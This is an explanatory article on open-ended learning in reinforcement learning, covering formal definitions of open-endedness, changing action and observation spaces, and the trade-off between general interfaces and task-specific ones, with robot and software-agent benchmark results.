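# Open-ended learning when the task is unknown in advance and the agent's observations and actions change

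## What ordinary reinforcement learning fixes in advance

Open-ended learning is a branch of machine learning for agents whose designers could not list their tasks in advance. An agent here is a robot or program that observes its surroundings and acts on them. New tasks keep arriving, and what the agent can observe and do may change as it learns new skills or people give it new tools. Much of the work comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a good deal of preparation by hand before learning starts, and in open-ended learning the designer can no longer do that preparation.

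### One robot and one table

The preparation is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision problem. An MDP has four main parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R, a number that scores what happens. For a household robot that has to move a plate, a glass, a mug and a fork from a table to a dish rack, a designer might set up the MDP as follows (the numbers are invented).

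| Part of the MDP | For the table-clearing robot | What the designer took for granted |
|---|---|---|
| States | Each item is on the table, in the gripper, in the rack or broken: 189 combinations | Only these four items matter |
| Actions | Grasp the plate, the glass, the mug or the fork; put the held item in the rack | The arm works, and someone has already programmed a grasp |
| Transitions | Grasping the glass succeeds with probability 0.90, misses with 0.08, breaks it with 0.02 | This kitchen, this gripper, dry glasses |
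| Reward | +1 for each item in the rack, −5 for each breakage | "Clearing" means the rack, and one breakage cancels five successes |

The gripper is empty in 81 of the 189 states and holds something in the other 108. None of the states includes a candle, so the robot cannot take one into account, even if it is burning. The designer usually does not write down the transition probabilities, since the agent can learn from the results of its attempts, but still determines them by choosing the kitchen, the arm and the gripper. The Markov property also requires the current state to contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. If a glass slips more often when the robot has just rinsed it, and the state does not record wetness, the model is wrong.

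A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it has observed. "If the gripper is empty and the glass is on the table, grasp the glass" is one line of a policy. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

The single action "grasp the glass" requires a long series of motor commands. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) formalized such skills as options. An option consists of a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. Their door-opening option has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob; it stops when the door is open, and the agent may start it only where there is a door. A primitive action, the lowest level that the agent controls, is an option that always lasts one step.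 The designer again chooses that lowest level, so the five actions in the table are primitive for the table-clearing agent even though whoever programmed the arm would treat them as skills.

Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with a fixed way of scoring. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks where the tasks come one after another. Their protocols also set the order of the tasks, how often to evaluate, how to normalise the scores and whether the agent can see where one task ends. Researchers have to know the tasks before they can write such a protocol.

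### When the designer does not know the task

If the manufacturer ships the robot without knowing what its owner will ask for, the first thing the designer can't specify is the reward function. In *Open-Ended Learning*, Doncieux, Filliat and colleagues (2018) distinguish the reward an agent observes at a given moment from the reward function it needs for learning. In an ordinary MDP, the designer supplies that function, which defines which states earn reward. Here the robot receives only a stream of numbers. If a +1 arrives as the glass goes into the rack, the robot can't tell whether it was for the glass, for any item at all, or for freeing that corner of the table. More attempts can settle this if the states contain the right information, but a designer who doesn't know the task can't be sure that they do. If the owner rewards the robot for clearing empty glasses and scolds it for taking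 full ones, no function of the 189 states will fit, because none of them records whether a glass is full.

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, object that in this framework each task's reward still comes from outside, while designers cannot supply reward functions for tasks they cannot anticipate. The objection is weaker when an owner gives the reward on the spot. But the robot also needs something to learn from when the owner is out, and for this the 2018 framework relies on intrinsic motivation, a learning signal that the agent generates itself.

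The designer may also not know the domain, meaning the surroundings in which the robot does the task. Floor-cleaning robots show how much trouble this alone can cause. Their designers know the task perfectly and have tuned the machines for years, and people have bought millions of them. Yet Doncieux, Bredeche and colleagues (2020) point out in *DREAM Architecture* that a significant number of buyers stop using the robot because its behaviour does not suit their home.

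With reward and domain both unknown, the designer has no basis for choosing the 189 states and five actions. One fallback is to give the agent every camera pixel and every motor command. That rules out very little, but it makes learning slow. An arm that moves at random rarely touches an object, so the data it collects contain almost nothing about objects. In 2018 Doncieux and colleagues assumed that no single state and action space could work efficiently for all the tasks such an agent will meet. But Sigaud and colleagues see no obvious reason why building new spaces should be necessary for open-ended learning.

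The 2020 paper defines an open-ended learner by two conditions. The learner can master a task even though its designer knew neither the task nor the domain, and it gathers experience over time and can carry knowledge from one learning session to another. A robot that could learn any chore in any home but started from nothing every time would not meet the second condition. A robot that improved steadily on a list of chores written by its manufacturer would not meet the first, because its designer knew the tasks. The definition limits only what the designer knows, so the robot's owner may know exactly what she wants it to do.

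The definition does not mention states or actions, but Doncieux and colleagues argue that a designer who does not know the task cannot define a suitable MDP for it, so the robot has to find suitable states and actions itself. In their architecture, a separate, slower loop does this. The sensors, the motors and the learning algorithm still stay fixed. The task can also be only partly unknown. The designer of a household robot knows that it will work in a household, and anyone who applies the definition has to decide how much of such knowledge to allow.

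### Multitask, continual and lifelong learning

Several older fields also deal with more than one task. In multitask learning, an agent trains together on a fixed, known set of tasks. Transfer learning carries knowledge from source tasks to a target task, regardless of whether the agent keeps its old abilities. In continual learning, tasks arrive in sequence, and the agent must learn each new one without catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities. A common measure of forgetting is the score on a task just after training on it minus the score on that task at the end of the whole sequence, with negative results counted as zero. For example, a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 is a forgetting of 0.3. This measure assumes that the tasks can be listed and that the sequence ends.

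"Lifelong learning" has no settled meaning, so readers have to check what each paper measures. Pan and colleagues find that lifelong learning research mostly stresses adapting quickly to new tasks, while continual learning research stresses avoiding forgetting. Sigaud and colleagues report nearly the reverse: "lifelong" usually refers to avoiding forgetting, and a recent formal definition of continual reinforcement learning does not mention forgetting.

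Lifelong learning originally held the interface (the agent's observations and actions taken together) constant. Thrun and Mitchell (1995), in *Lifelong Robot Learning*, wanted robots to learn the regularities common to many tasks and so need less practice on each. According to Doncieux and colleagues, their definition assumes that all tasks share state and action spaces known in advance. Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, worked with a robot called Xavier that chose one of seven movements every three seconds, using 46 sensor values (24 from sonar, 10 from a laser and 12 from a camera). For each movement, a neural network learned to predict the next 46 values from the current ones, and these networks carried knowledge from one task to the next. With them, Xavier learned to drive to a fixed marker in fewer than 19 attempts, compared with 24 without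 them. For markers in arbitrary places, the figures were 25 and 35. The gain is useful but rests on only seven experiments. The method also depended on a fixed interface, because a new movement would have had no network and an additional sensor value would not have fitted into any of the existing ones.

In theory, continual reinforcement learning is broader than this. The most general definition in Pan and colleagues lets every part of the problem change over time: states, actions, rewards, transitions, observations and the function that produces observations from states. In practice, the benchmarks mostly vary the rewards and transitions, sometimes the observations, and keep the states and actions fixed. An earlier review, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also describes changing action spaces and observation functions as less common, but notes that they may be very important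 for particular applications. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) studies robots that must cope with sudden change, but still models the change as a switch between two MDPs with different transitions and rewards and the same states and actions.

Open-ended learning differs from the older fields partly by custom, since few experiments change the agent's observations or actions, although the general theory of continual learning already allows this. It also differs by definition, since the older fields do not require the designer not to know the tasks. In *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks*, Nguyen (2024) describes open-ended learning as multitask learning with a set of tasks that is not known in advance, and concludes that the state, action and task spaces have no prior bound.

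### Learned, supplied and lost actions

An agent's set of actions can change when the agent combines old actions into a skill, when someone gives it new means of acting, or when it loses existing ones.

Suppose the table-clearing robot learns to stack the plate and the mug and carry them together, and stores this as a skill. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) treats such skills, called options, as essentially new actions. That is right for the learning algorithm, which now has a longer list to choose from, but the skill consists of commands the robot could already issue one at a time. Sutton and colleagues state formally that adding options does not change the best achievable value of any state, because an agent can ultimately do just as well with primitive actions.

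A new skill can greatly change what an agent does in practice without changing what it can ultimately do. In their example, an agent plans a route through a grid of four rooms, working backwards from the goal. When the agent had skills for walking to a doorway and the goal was itself a doorway, the planner found a complete optimal policy after two rounds of calculation. With single steps, two rounds had spread the correct values only two cells from the goal. A robot with limited time may therefore never find through single commands what a skill makes easy. But skills cannot safely replace primitive actions. When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway skills alone could never reach it.

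New means, such as hardware, software tools and permissions, can let an agent produce effects that no sequence of its old actions could. For example, a robot that receives a motorised key can open the front door. In the MDP, the action set gains an action that leads to states that previously had probability zero, and the agent has no experience of them. The best achievable value cannot fall as long as the old actions remain, and it may rise. Not every addition has this result (a second command for the same grasp adds nothing), but of the three changes only this one can have it. For a software agent, a script that it writes from commands it may already run is a skill, whereas a password to a payment system is a new means.

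Permissions are awkward to classify. Before an agent gains permission to unlock a door, the command "unlock the door" may already exist but return an error. In that case, gaining permission formally changes the transitions and leaves the action set as it was. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt by using their recent history as input, groups changes in the action interface with changes in what an action does, and separates both from drifting rewards and gradual shifts in dynamics. This separation is useful in practice because a full record of past experience may help an agent track a slowly changing reward but harm its performance after an abrupt remapping of actions. When judging what an agent can do, how a change is classified matters less than whether the agent can now bring about something it could not before.

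An agent can also lose actions, as when a wrist motor fails, a supplier withdraws a tool, or an administrator revokes a permission. Any stored skill that uses the missing action may then fail too. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) formalizes the general problem of changing actions, with one state space for all tasks and an action set that changes from each task to the next. To keep the problem manageable, it assumes a finite set of discrete actions and a task logic that stays the same after the change.

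Observations change in similar ways. The robot can learn to compute a new feature from its camera image, such as "this plate is dirty". This may speed up learning considerably, but it adds no information because the feature is computed from pixels the robot already had. A new sensor can add information. With a scale in its gripper, the robot can tell a full opaque mug from an empty one by lifting it slightly, even though both look the same to the camera. When a sensor breaks, the robot can no longer tell some situations apart, and a policy that relied on the difference starts to make mistakes even though every action still works.

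### Where the idea came from

The earliest use of "open-ended" for intelligent machines that Sigaud and colleagues could find is from A. V. Reader in 1969. Reader argued that the range of tasks a human intellect can master is, as far as anyone knows, infinite, so comparing a machine with a human task by task would never finish. A machine could keep up only by being open-ended itself, which required it to learn. The robotics version dates from around 2000. In *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, a 2001 article in *Science*, Weng, McClelland and colleagues contrasted the usual procedure, in which an engineer designs a representation for a given task, with a "developmental program", whose author does not know what future owners will teach the robot. Their robot, SAIL, learned from a human minder who pressed a "good" or "bad" button. Meanwhile, researchers in artificial life,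 who simulate evolution on computers, were asking under what conditions an evolving system keeps producing new forms, since most of their programs settled into a fixed state or a cycle. Doncieux and colleagues describe open-ended evolution as the steady production of life forms that are both new and adapted. They took these two conditions from species and ecosystems and applied them to a single individual, counting a robot's behaviour as adapted if it fulfils a goal.

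## How to tell whether a learning problem is open-ended

The artificial-life researchers asked when a system keeps producing new forms, but their question doesn't settle who decides what is new or whether novelty is enough to make a system open-ended. Since 2023, researchers have proposed at least three formal definitions that can be used as tests. The tests give different results even for very simple systems, such as an agent that counts ever higher, a television showing random noise and a panel of ten switches.

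### New tokens for ever

Sigaud and colleagues define a process as anything that generates tokens over time. A token can be an organism, a goal, a policy or a whole MDP. An observer considers the process open-ended if, for any time t, there is a later time t′ at which the process generates a token that is new to that observer. The observer may be a person judging by eye or a program that measures how much tokens differ. New tokens can be rare, so a robot that found one new chore a year forever would count as open-ended.

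The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct tokens. If the observer has counted n of them by time t, the count must reach at least n + 1 at some later time, and by the same argument it eventually passes any number. This requirement separates open-ended learning from continual reinforcement learning, which one formal definition describes as a problem where the best agents never settle on a single policy. A robot that alternates between a summer routine and a winter routine does nothing new after the first year, even though it never settles on one policy.

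Sigaud and colleagues apply the idea to reinforcement learning by describing a problem in terms of its observations, its primitive actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of the next observation from the whole history so far. An open-ended problem is a sequence of such problems in which an open-ended process generates at least one of the following: the observation space, the action space or the options built on it, the transition function, the reward function, or entire problems. If the owner of the table-clearing robot keeps inventing chores, the rewards are open-ended even though the robot's camera and gripper stay the same. The problem would also be open-ended if the robot had only one chore but a workshop kept sending it new kinds of gripper, because the action space would then be open-ended.

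For agents with goals, the definition uses a reward function that takes the goal as an additional input, so that one function can score many goals. The problem is open-ended if the goals come from an open-ended process. Some trivial problems meet this definition, such as an agent whose goal is to count to N, with N rising each time. Another is a vehicle whose target speed approaches its maximum without reaching it (9 km/h, then 9.9, then 9.99), because each target is a new number.

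Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in the field uses "open-ended learning" to mean an endless supply of trivial novelties, and they suggest two remedies. The first is a more demanding observer, who accepts only tokens that are substantially or interestingly new, but it is hard to define "interestingly". The second is to look at where the goals come from. In a first-order problem, all goals come from one goal space, such as the possible positions of a plate. In a second-order problem, one open-ended process generates new goal spaces and another generates goals within each. A robot that starts with the positions of plates might then learn about their cleanliness, and later about the order in which guests like to be served. But goal spaces can be trivial too. Counting in ones, then in twos, then in threes and so on produces new goal spaces endlessly, and the paper leaves the conditions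 that would exclude such cases to future work.

### Novel but learnable

In the definition of Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, "new to the observer" means hard for the observer to predict. A system produces a series of artifacts. After seeing the first t of them, the observer has a statistical model that predicts any later artifact, say number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is, and E stands for the average over whatever is random in the artifacts. The system is open-ended for this observer if two conditions hold:

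- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who keeps watching finds each future artifact easier to predict, but if the observer stops learning at any point, there will always be a later artifact that is harder to predict.

In an exercise with the counting agent, an observer always guesses that later numbers will equal the last one seen, and the loss is the size of the error.

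| Numbers seen so far | Loss for 8 | Loss for 9 | Loss for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The losses rise along each row, which shows novelty, and fall down each column, which shows learnability, so the counting agent is open-ended for this limited observer. An observer who has worked out the rule "add one" predicts every number exactly. Its loss stays at zero from then on, so the numbers are no longer novel and the agent is not open-ended for that observer.

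The noisy television example comes from research on curiosity. Many curious agents learn a model that predicts what will happen next and receive its error as an intrinsic reward, so they seek out what they cannot yet predict. Random noise undermines this method because the error never goes away. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) explains that even with a perfect model, the expected reward equals the entropy, or amount of randomness, of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random thing it can find. The experimenters tested this by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel.

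Hughes and colleagues use two versions of the television. In the first, every picture is uniform random noise. The observer can learn the distribution of the noise, but after that no later picture is harder to predict than any other, so the television is no longer novel to the observer. In the second, someone with a remote control occasionally switches the television to an arbitrary new distribution. The observer may keep seeing novel pictures, but knowing the earlier distributions doesn't help it predict the next one, so the television isn't learnable.

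The inequalities use averages over random outcomes, but a real agent sees one picture at a time and has to estimate how much of its error it can never remove. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains a second network, the critic, to make this estimate, and rewards the agent only for error above it. Suppose the agent watches a fair coin, coded 0 and 1. The best prediction is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 on every toss. An agent rewarded for raw error receives 0.5 per toss forever, but once the critic predicts an error of 0.5, the reward falls to about zero. In a small grid world with both learnable and random events, the world model learned faster and became more accurate with this method than with rewards for raw error or for going to rarely visited places.

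An agent can also get trapped by an endless series of new observations that aren't noise. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes an agent that would ignore a television switching between a few preset pictures but could watch forever if the television showed an infinite series of new ones. This second television is similar to the counting agent.

Taken literally, learnability requires every additional artifact to lower the expected loss for every future artifact, so a single confusing artifact violates it. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version in which the loss only has to be unlikely to rise. They also allow a system to be open-ended up to a time horizon. One example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty begins to level off after about a month of training, so they call it finitely open-ended with that horizon. A claim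 that a system is open-ended means little without a stated time horizon.

Language models are harder to classify. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. They conceded that the argument is weaker if the model is retrained on new data or its context changes. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which builds on their definition, places self-evolving agents and language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended systems.

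### How much information a reward requires

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) argue that an agent can produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting better at anything. Their own definition ties open-endedness to reward. It covers bandits, which are decision problems without changing states. In each round of a bandit problem, the agent picks an action, also called an arm, and receives a reward.

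*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates the idea with a game. Each day a student may recite any number of digits of π to a teacher, who pays more for a longer correct sequence and charges more for a longer wrong one. A student who starts out knowing none of the digits can always gain by learning one more. For a more abstract version of the game, the paper proves that an agent that ever stops exploring is not optimal. An agent that only explores is not optimal either, because wrong guesses lose money that it has to earn back. In most bandit problems, by contrast, exploration gradually stops being worthwhile.

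Zhu and Van Roy measure the need for knowledge with the bit-equivalent. Let θ stand for everything the designer does not know about the environment and A for the action that the agent chooses. The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how strongly the choice of action depends on the unknown facts. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information with which an agent can reach that level:

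B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A whose expected reward is at least ρ.

B is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose one of ten levers gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Pulling a lever blindly earns 0.1 on average, so B(0.1) = 0. To earn 1 every time, the agent has to know which lever gives the reward, so B(1) = log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats.

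An environment is open-ended if, for some agent, the bit-equivalent of the average expected reward over the first T rounds grows at least in proportion to T. Doubling the length of the run must then roughly double the information needed to achieve that agent's performance.

Ordinary bandits are not open-ended because the agent runs out of useful things to learn. Choosing from a finite set of actions never takes more information than the logarithm of their number, which is 2.30 nats for ten levers. This limit holds even if the agent learns an unlimited amount. For example, if each lever's reward is a fixed real number between 0 and 1 and there is no noise, one pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, but nearly all of that information is useless for choosing among ten levers. In a linear bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the agent keeps measuring the same d weights.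 With Gaussian noise, the information it can gain over T steps grows only like d log T.

Giving the agent infinitely many levers does not make the problem open-ended if their average payouts are drawn independently from the same distribution. After T rounds the agent has tried at most T levers, and identifying the best of those takes at most log T nats of information. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles this limit, from 6.9 nats to 13.8. Zhu and Van Roy suspect that the independence is the cause. Pulling one lever gives the agent no information about the others, and it can pull only one at a time.

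Zhu and Van Roy therefore construct a bandit in which knowledge accumulates. It works like an endless row of switches. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their hidden values, plus noise. Each value comes from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so only about 16% of the switches are worth turning on. Once the agent knows that switch 3 is good, it can leave that switch on while it tries switch 40. An agent that knew the values of the first m switches could expect a reward of about 0.083m per round. Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information.

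An agent confined to the first M switches still fails. It has 2^M possible settings, and choosing one of them takes at most log 2^M = M log 2 nats. For M = 10, there are 1,024 settings and the cap is 6.93 nats, regardless of the learning algorithm or the length of the run. The perfect setting of ten switches takes less than this, about 4.4 nats, because most switches should stay off.

### Widening the set of switches

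Removing the limit altogether does not work either. Thompson sampling is a standard method for bandits in which the agent draws one plausible version of the environment from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best in that version. In each draw, about 16% of the untested switches look good. With infinitely many untested switches, the agent would have to turn on infinitely many of them, which the rules forbid. A very long finite row is nearly as bad. With 1,000 untested switches, the agent turns on about 159, each worth −1 on average, so it can expect to lose about 159 points on them in that round.

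Truncated Thompson sampling applies the same method to a window of switches that gradually widens. Zhu and Van Roy divide time into epochs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds. In each epoch, the number of switches in the window is a fixed fraction α of the number of rounds, with a minimum of one. The fraction must be small, or the losses from trying bad switches would cancel the gains from good ones. Their proof requires α to be below about 1/18,000. With α = 1/20,000, an epoch of about a million rounds has a window of 52 switches, and the next epoch has 104. An agent that knew all the switches in its window could expect about 4.3 points per round in the shorter epoch and 8.7 in the longer one.

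The agent has to learn the values first, but the proof shows that it loses little enough reward while learning them for its reward per round to grow in proportion to time. At two nats or more per unit of reward, the bit-equivalent grows at least as fast, so the environment is open-ended. A matching upper bound shows that no agent can do better than linear growth here.

This proof is about one constructed bandit. The hidden values never change, the agent's actions don't affect the next round, and the designer must supply the schedule for the window. Zhu and Van Roy warn that methods that need such a schedule may be fragile in practice, and they suggest studying changing environments and environments with states next. Every switch is also there from the first round, so widening the window changes which actions the agent considers, whereas a robot that receives a motorised key gains a new action.

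### A counter, a television and ten switches

The result of the new-token test depends on what counts as a token. If each setting of a panel of ten on-off switches is a token, the panel can produce only 1,024 different tokens. If a token is a sequence of settings, the panel can keep producing new ones indefinitely, because sequences can always get longer. Sigaud and colleagues allow both choices, since they mention trajectories as possible tokens.

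A television screen with 100 black-or-white pixels can show 2^100 different pictures, or about 10^30. Strictly speaking, it can't keep showing new pictures forever, though no observer will live long enough to see them all. If brightness varies continuously, the number of possible pictures is infinite, and an observer who compares pixels will find every picture new, while one who sees only "static" will find nothing new after the first.

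The bit-equivalent does not apply to merely watching television, which involves no actions or reward. Counting can be treated as a bandit problem if the agent earns N points for counting to N. The agent's actions and reward are then unlimited, but the problem still fails the test for open-endedness. The agent can earn a thousand points by counting to a thousand without learning anything, so the bit-equivalent of every reward level is zero.

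| System | New tokens for ever? | Novel and learnable? | Linear growth in the bit-equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that counts ever higher | Yes, if each number is new to the observer | Yes for an observer who repeats the last number; no for one who knows the rule | No: 0 nats at every reward level |
| Noisy television | Only with infinitely many pictures and an observer who tells them apart | No: uniform noise stops being novel, and arbitrary channel changes are not learnable | Does not apply |
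| Panel of ten switches | No, if tokens are settings; yes, if they are sequences of any length | No, if the agent repeats a fixed order or sets the switches at random | No: at most 6.93 nats |

### Does performance have to improve?

Sigaud and colleagues say the main limitation of their definition is that it does not require any progress. An agent that takes on new goals forever and fails at all of them still faces an open-ended problem. The definition of Hughes and colleagues requires the observer's predictions to improve, but not the agent's performance, though the agent may improve too. They count AlphaGo, the program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, as open-ended because it kept finding policies that surprised and beat human experts, who could then learn from them. But a series of novel, learnable and useless policies would also satisfy the inequalities in their definition.

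Someone who has to judge a robot will probably want Zhu and Van Roy's stronger requirement, but it has odd results too. They show that a version of the endless row of switches with rewards squeezed between 0 and 1 is still open-ended. Each tenfold cut in the distance to a perfect score raises their lower bound on the necessary information by 4.6 nats, so the agent keeps needing more knowledge long after anyone could notice the improvement. Their definition also doesn't count a problem as open-ended if the robot's owner keeps asking for different chores worth one point each, because the reward per chore never rises above one. Yet the robot might learn something new every week, which is much closer to what most people in robotics mean by open-ended learning.

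### Who is the observer?

Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from the designs, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would find nothing novel in them. The observer's memory also matters. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles stops benefiting from a longer reading history once she begins to forget the early articles. A system can stop being open-ended for people if it becomes so good that they can no longer understand what it produces.

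They respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that whether a system is open-ended becomes an objective matter once the observer is fixed. The loss function must also be chosen without knowledge of the system, or an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and score things it made up. They say it is an open question whether all reasonable observers would agree. Observers might agree if their predictions all came close to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation and favours the simpler ones.

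*On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness* (2024) rejects attempts to measure open-endedness. Any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually stop fitting that model, so the paper recommends studying the mechanisms instead. This problem is serious for a measure built on a preset list of features. It is less serious for an observer that keeps learning, although that observer still has a fixed loss function. A count of novelties in a finite run can also only suggest what would come later.

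*TerraLingua* (2026) uses a more flexible observer. In a simulated world, agents run by language models gather food, reproduce and leave texts for later generations. A separate "AI Anthropologist", also based on language models, interprets the logs and texts without influencing the agents. It doesn't need a complete list of what might be interesting in advance, but its judgements still depend on its models and instructions.

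The bit-equivalent depends on the designer's initial uncertainty, which has a role similar to the observer's. In Zhu and Van Roy's framework, θ is random because the designer does not know it. If the designer already knew the value of every switch, the same row would contain no information to gain, and every attainable reward would have a bit-equivalent of zero.

### Where do the rewards come from?

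The 2018 framework of Doncieux and colleagues, which Sigaud co-authored, builds the agent's goals from the external reward for each task. Sigaud and colleagues object that designers cannot supply rewards for tasks they do not foresee. They prefer the opposite order, in which intrinsic motivation leads the agent to goals and reaching a goal produces the reward.

Their own reward function, which takes the goal as an input, solves part of the problem. A single rule, "the plate is within a centimetre of the target", can score infinitely many target positions, including ones the designer never thought of, but it can't score whether the plate is clean. When goals come from a new goal space, someone or something has to supply a new way of recognising success, and the definition doesn't specify how. The same objection applies to Zhu and Van Roy's bit-equivalent, which can be calculated only after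 the designer has written down how rewards depend on the unknown θ and how likely each value of θ is. The designer can do this in two lines for the endless row of switches, but nobody can do it for a household robot whose owner has not yet decided what she wants.

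## Choosing between one fixed interface and a new one for each task

Before the first task arrives, the designer of an open-ended learner has to decide what the agent can observe and do. One option is to give it a single general interface for every task, such as camera images and motor commands for a robot, or text, code, keyboard and mouse for a software agent. A large neural network then has to learn what matters in each task. The other option is to have the agent build a small set of states and actions for each new task. A small set can make learning much faster, but it also rules out most of what the agent could do.

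### A trillion sequences or 256

Suppose an agent has four primitive actions and a task takes 20 steps. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible action sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take almost 35,000 years. If the agent instead has four skills that last five steps each, it fills the 20 steps with four skills in a row. There are only 4^4 = 256 such sequences, which the agent could try in a little over four minutes at the same rate.

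An agent that uses only the skills can carry out just those 256 sequences, which are one in 4.3 billion of the original ones. If the task needs any other sequence, further searching won't find it. Suppose the primitive actions are single steps north, south, east and west across an open grid, and each skill is five steps in one direction. After 20 single steps the agent can be in any of 441 cells, but after four skills, which also take 20 steps, it can be in only 25. If the agent keeps the single steps as well as the skills, it can reach all 441 cells again. But it then has slightly more than 1.1 trillion possible plans, so it saves time only if it tries the skills first.

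Counting a trillion sequences also overstates the difficulty, because they all end in one of 441 cells. A learner whose state is its current cell can treat different routes to that cell alike, but one that sees only camera images must first discover which images show the same cell. Good states can therefore greatly reduce search even if the actions stay primitive.

### One interface and a large network

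Many recent robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a text instruction into movements. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one with about five billion parameters on data from many kinds of robot. The model takes up to four camera views, the robot's joint positions and a text prompt, and produces the next 50 steps of movement.

The model folded shirts with a pair of large industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although no laundry data had been collected on those arms. Most of the folding data came from smaller, lighter arms. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the large arms remotely and had never folded a shirt with them either, succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms, whereas people operating the smaller robot often tilted the gripper. This change in grip didn't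 require anyone to define a new "grasp" action.

The model often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, compared with 60–80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell which tasks are really new because the dataset is so large. The system also uses some abstractions its designers chose. One network can divide a chore into short instructions such as "open the fridge door", and another can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

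Pretraining on images and text reduces the amount of robot data needed, which addresses the old objection that raw interfaces need too much data. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected pretrained models of different sizes to the same trainable action module. On one set of simulated table-top tasks, a model with 552 billion parameters reached 87.8% success from 10 demonstrations per task, while a model with 2 billion reached 85.6% from 50. When they changed the objects or scenes, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time, and the smaller ones at most 31.3%.

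GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, can control a robot arm without a separately trained action policy. It outputs numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper and how wide to open it, and conventional software converts these into joint movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the Galbot Team, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 trials on ten simulated tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, while π0.5, an earlier relative of π0.7, succeeded in 18.

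Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, ran more than 2,000 trials with Astra and found much larger differences between tasks. Astra succeeded in 76.0% of trials on a simulated two-armed benchmark, but only 11.1% on tasks that required precise alignment and coordinated turning and moving. On real robots, it succeeded in 40% of trials.

For software agents, the general interface is a screenshot with a mouse and keyboard. OSWorld-Verified tests this interface on 369 desktop tasks, including spreadsheets, creative programs and system settings. Humans score 72.4% on these tasks, according to gentic.news. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August 2026 without writing code or receiving a structured description of the screen.

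Longer tasks are still a problem. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes per task, but this score includes partial credit, which can make a large difference. In a run with modified tasks and grading, Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.

### Fingers, legs and a slow controller

The Galbot Team also tested Astra on movements that require many joints to work together. In one task, a robot hand had to keep turning a cylinder in its fingers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for this task alone kept the cylinder within the permitted error for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 0.51% for Astra.

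Walking was also difficult. For each half-second of movement, Astra had to produce 1,625 numbers that fitted together, and none of its five attempts reached the end of the obstacle course. The last attempt lasted 30 seconds of simulated time and took 250 calls to the model, averaging almost 40 seconds each. The simulator paused during these calls, for about two and three-quarter hours in total, which a real robot couldn't do in the middle of a step.

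Their kitchen experiments compared Astra alone, the learned policy π0.5 alone, and the two combined, all from the same starting positions. In the combination, Astra could accept the movements π0.5 proposed, replace them, or give π0.5 a different instruction. Each result below covers 25 simulated attempts.

| Kitchen tasks | Learned policy alone | Astra alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks from the policy's training | 52% | 28% | 52% |
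| Multi-step tasks from its training | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| Multi-step tasks new to the policy | 4% | 56% | 36% |

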